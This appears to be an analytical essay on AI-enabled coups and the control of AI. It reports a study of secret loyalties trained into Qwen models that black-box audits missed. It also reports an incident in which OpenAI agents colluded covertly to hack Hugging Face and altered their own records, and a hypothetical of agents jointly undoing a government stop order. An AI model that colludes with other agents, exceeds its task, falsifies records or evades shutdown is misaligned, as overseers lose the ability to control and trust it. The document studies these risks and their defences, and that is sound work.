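In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether a secret loyalty can be planted in a model and then found. They trained three sizes of an openly available model, Qwen-2.5, on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering violence that would help a particular politician, and the model encouraged him. In the others, the user gave no sign of such views or the politician was someone else, and the model refused.

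The training worked at all three model sizes. In new conversations that met all the trigger conditions, the models encouraged harmful action about 70 per cent of the time. They did so in at most one conversation in 40 when the user's extreme views were missing, and at most one in 100 when a different politician would benefit, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models, without looking at their weights. They used five techniques, including asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer for it. All five failed when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions worked in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts, and the other techniques mostly did worse.

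An auditor with no particular suspect could test every plausible one. Lamerton and Roger used about 20 automated conversations to test one suspect under one condition, so testing 200 suspects under 50 conditions would take 200,000 conversations. They consider this search too expensive, but a defence ministry equipping an army could probably afford it. The search would still miss a loyalty whose condition was not on the list. It would also raise false alarms, since models that had not been trained to be loyal sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme enough prompts.

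Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three rated highest was. These samples are tiny, but a single find would be enough to start an investigation. But the method depends on the planted data looking suspicious, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which innocent-looking data passed on hidden traits.

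Auditors may do better with more access. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that examine a model's inner workings may succeed where theirs failed.

A plotter has problems too. The loyalty in this experiment was crude, and it often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues more generally that nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will learn from its training. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained models only on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. A plotter who needs an army to change sides on a particular night can't rehearse in public, and every private test creates a record that somebody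 might find.

But he may not need a loyalty that requires the model to assess each situation. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor in one of the models, so that a fixed phrase triggered a fixed reply. It took fewer than 900 examples and then worked nearly every time. A signal that made machines ignore their usual commanders would be closer to this kind of backdoor, although nobody has shown that it would work in a real weapon.

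### Fewer witnesses inside the company

Planting a secret loyalty in a leading AI model used to require the help or silence of many engineers, any of whom could have exposed it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this protection is weakening. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code, and the share of research and development work they lead rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time.

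People see very little of this work directly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million records a week. Staff read about 50 of these, at most one in a million.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that an AI system with its own goals will sabotage the training of its successors. A disloyal executive could exploit the same lack of attention. This would still be difficult because people set the general direction of research and decide which models to release, and the automated monitors would read his instructions unless he could disable or change them. But he would need fewer accomplices each year, and some companies expect AI to be able to develop its own successors by 2027 or 2028.

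### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about whether owning an AI system is enough to control it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

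About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Many realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

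No human ordered the attack, and the agents weren't trying to gain political power. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent several days doing something it had not asked for, even though it had trained the models, had the weights and was running the computers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

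A would-be dictator might have the same trouble, because an army of robots that can coordinate against the rules of a test might also coordinate against him. A cautious plotter would worry about that, but it would be little comfort to everyone else. Forethought expects that if a coup succeeded with the help of AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, those systems might then take power for themselves.

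### An order that agents can undo together

Governments could also lose control of AI if several systems, each following its own rules, together undo a lawful order. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) work through a hypothetical case by hand in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*. A civilian government has ordered a dangerous AI program to stop, and five AI agents with different jobs run the computers the program was using.

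One agent, the scheduler, may mark a program as critical and prepare a standby copy. Another, the continuity controller, restarts critical programs that have a standby copy. Together they can defeat a government order to stop a program, though neither can do so alone. The order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it, so if the scheduler makes a new copy and the controller starts it, the program runs again while the official record still shows that it has stopped.

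Three agents can also defeat the order by a second route. A planning agent marks the program as critical, a cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the order as unauthorised, cancelling the order, and the controller restarts the program. Five agents can form 31 groups of one or more. Eight groups contain both the scheduler and the controller, and two more can use the second route without the scheduler, so ten can defeat the order. Someone who inspected the agents one at a time, starting from the moment of the order, would have found nothing wrong.

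Sahoo and Shenk find that a stop order can hold if it also covers every later copy, requires proof of where each program came from, and leaves programs off when a component fails. This makes legitimate restarts harder, which could be dangerous if the program ran air defences. They tested no real agents and make no claim about politics, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible. They also point out that a faction or a supplier can still fully control AI systems after the lawful government has lost control of them, so the public could lose control without any AI system rebelling.

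### Power cuts, human soldiers and rival AI

The government in that example could still cut off the electricity. Data centres are large buildings that need a great deal of power, and robots need charging, ammunition and spare parts. Factories that could supply a robot army take years to build and are hard to hide. If a plotter depends on all this, his opponents can bomb it, occupy it or switch it off.

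They would need to reach it first, and the plotter's machines would probably be guarding it. A coup can also be over within hours, and a drone carrying its own copy of a model can keep flying after the data centre shuts down, until its battery runs out. Physical dependence is therefore a greater obstacle to keeping power than to taking it, because a new ruler would still need electricians and mechanics unless robots had replaced them too.

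Forethought expects that they eventually could. It cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that this might fall below $1 as production grows. It also imagines a company that legally builds a huge robot industry, then orders its factories to make armed drones when the government tries to break it up. This may be a real danger, but it poorly supports the claim that control of violence reduces to control of information. The company's knowledge helped it get rich, but it relies on an arms industry to challenge the government.

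Armed forces are also still mostly human. Forethought replies that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when they could prevent others from intervening. But by Lanchester's square law, 1,000 robots fighting 10,000 soldiers in the open would each have to be a hundred times as effective as a soldier to be evenly matched. A small robot force would therefore need most of the army to stand aside, which again depends on what officers expect of one another. Robots would still help the plotter, though much less than Arendt's push button would. They would be like a very reliable presidential guard, because nobody could talk them into changing sides and every officer would know it.

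For now, competition is a reasonable answer to the danger of exclusive access, because rivals will have AI too. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold similar models, and a plotter's opponents could also buy them. Publicly available models may understate the leader's advantage, though, since the agents that companies use internally are ahead of those they sell. Pistillo and colleagues also quote companies that expect an early lead could grow into a lasting one.

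Sharing AI capabilities widely does much less to counter singular loyalty. A president who persuades the army to buy obedient robots doesn't need better AI than anyone else, only robots that work. Members of parliament could subscribe to an equally good model and still have no robots. Heads of state can also most easily demand obedience openly, because they already have the legal right to give orders.

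### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Forethought's most direct remedy is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection that officers like Xu Qinxian provide, and would work best against flagrantly illegal orders, such as an instruction to arrest the whole parliament.

In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually say that the law supports them. If the machines followed their own reading of the law, clever lawyers would be invited to look for loopholes. If they had to defer to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup themselves, as Forethought admits. Commanders can also give a law-abiding machine false information. If they tell it that terrorists have seized the parliament, it may judge an attack on the building lawful and carry it out.

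Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, which would leave any insurrection to human soldiers. The rule would be easier to test than "follow the law" and would block many kinds of coup. But governments facing a real rebellion would be tempted to lift it, and the next update could remove any rule that exists only in a model's training. Several independent people would therefore have to approve each update, as well as any order to a large group of weapons.

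An off-switch that doesn't depend on the model's judgement would be a further safeguard, but whoever held it could also disable the country's defences. Commanders would object, as the Pentagon did when it thought Anthropic might have such power.

### More than one supplier

Governments could also buy military AI from several companies, so that one company's hidden loyalty would not affect the whole army. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of having been secretly compromised. A government with one supplier then faces a 10 per cent chance that its entire robot force is disloyal. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that at least two-thirds of the force is disloyal is 2.8 per cent.

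Spreading the contracts raises the probability of at least one compromised supplier from 10 to 27 per cent. This makes a small disloyal force more likely but a large one much less likely. The change is worthwhile if the loyal robots would stop the disloyal ones, but not if a third of the force could take the capital before anybody reacted.

The figures also depend on the suppliers being independent. If all three used the same company's AI to design their robots, one hidden loyalty could reach the whole force, and the probability would return to about 10 per cent. Forethought therefore wants the robots to come from different AI projects as well as different manufacturers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that a government should not get its testing tools from the company whose model it is testing. It cites an experiment in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a backdoor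 in a safety monitor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

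This is a clear improvement on testing a finished model from the outside, where Lamerton and Roger's techniques failed. An evaluator who works in the building might notice that an executive has unusual access to a model or that some training records are missing. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas the AI companies set up these arrangements and decided their terms.

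OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues this kind of access for the Hugging Face investigation, and they found a great deal in six days from more than a thousand unredacted records. They also found that agents had made small-scale alterations to some of their own records, so even full access to the records may not reveal everything. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked that outside investigators also be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. Searching training data would also be one of the better ways to look for a planted loyalty.

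### Keeping thieves out and letting inspectors in

Strong security is necessary because a thief who gets a model's weights can train away its refusals. The obvious precautions are to let fewer people use the strongest models, keep their abilities secret and tell outsiders as little as possible. But these precautions can also let a few people gain exclusive access without anyone noticing. Security against foreign spies doesn't protect the public from the people who control access to the models. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders with direct access to the training systems and data, along with foreign states and terrorists, among those who might plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

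Samuel Shadrach thinks that secrets are getting harder to keep anyway, and that this is mostly good. In *One pager* (2025) he argues that cheap computers have made hacking and espionage cheaper, and that information, once acquired, is rarely lost, so the number of parties who know a secret can rise but hardly ever falls. He guesses that once about 50 parties know a secret, it is bound to become public. Simple arithmetic supports this guess. If each party has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 23 per cent with five parties and 92 per cent with 50.

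Shadrach expects this to make elites more accountable, because the public could see what powerful organisations really want and coordinate to shut down or replace the bad ones. He accepts that weapon designs would leak too. He would prefer a worldwide halt to developing superintelligent AI, but if someone builds it, he wants several organisations to have it and the public to know each one's aims. He fears that AI serving a small group could otherwise support a lasting dictatorship, and he thinks leaks about how that group makes decisions might help prevent this.

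Shadrach's argument is strongest for plans at an early stage. An executive who is planting a loyalty depends on nobody finding out, so one leak could ruin him while the army and the courts can still act. The argument is weaker once the executive has the robots. Beijing's residents knew where the army's columns were, but that didn't stop the troops. Leaks could also be one-sided, since a ruler with better security than his opponents could read their messages while hiding his own. Shadrach himself warns that complete surveillance, unlike the nearly complete kind he expects, might make dictatorships last much longer.

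Publishing model weights is the most radical form of openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that it is the only way an AI system can truly belong to its user, but that it also makes it impossible to keep the system from criminals. Published weights would do much to prevent exclusive access, although most people could not afford to run as many copies as a large company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers test how dangerous a model is, then decide how openly to release it. Forethought reaches a similar position by comparing the risk of a coup with the risk that dangerous abilities spread. It would publish most abilities but share the most dangerous ones only with auditors, several branches of government and other trusted bodies, so that no group has them alone.

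Protecting a model's weights from theft conflicts only partly with inspection. An inspector mostly needs to know who can give the model instructions, who approved its training data, and whether anyone has an unmonitored copy. A company can show him these records without letting the weights leave the building. A thorough audit also requires running the model and examining its inner workings, and each additional person who can do that is another person a spy might bribe. But six evaluators add little risk in a company with thousands of employees, and they make it much harder for its executives to hide what they are doing.

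A company can disclose who owns it without revealing anything about its models. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes what Anthropic disclosed when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away most of their wealth and keep that vote, which ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders will have almost no control. Dividing power between the trust and the founders provides some check, but the rules that give the trust its role can be amended. To judge the risk of a coup, outsiders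 would also need to know who can give instructions to the company's most capable models day to day, which voting rights don't settle.
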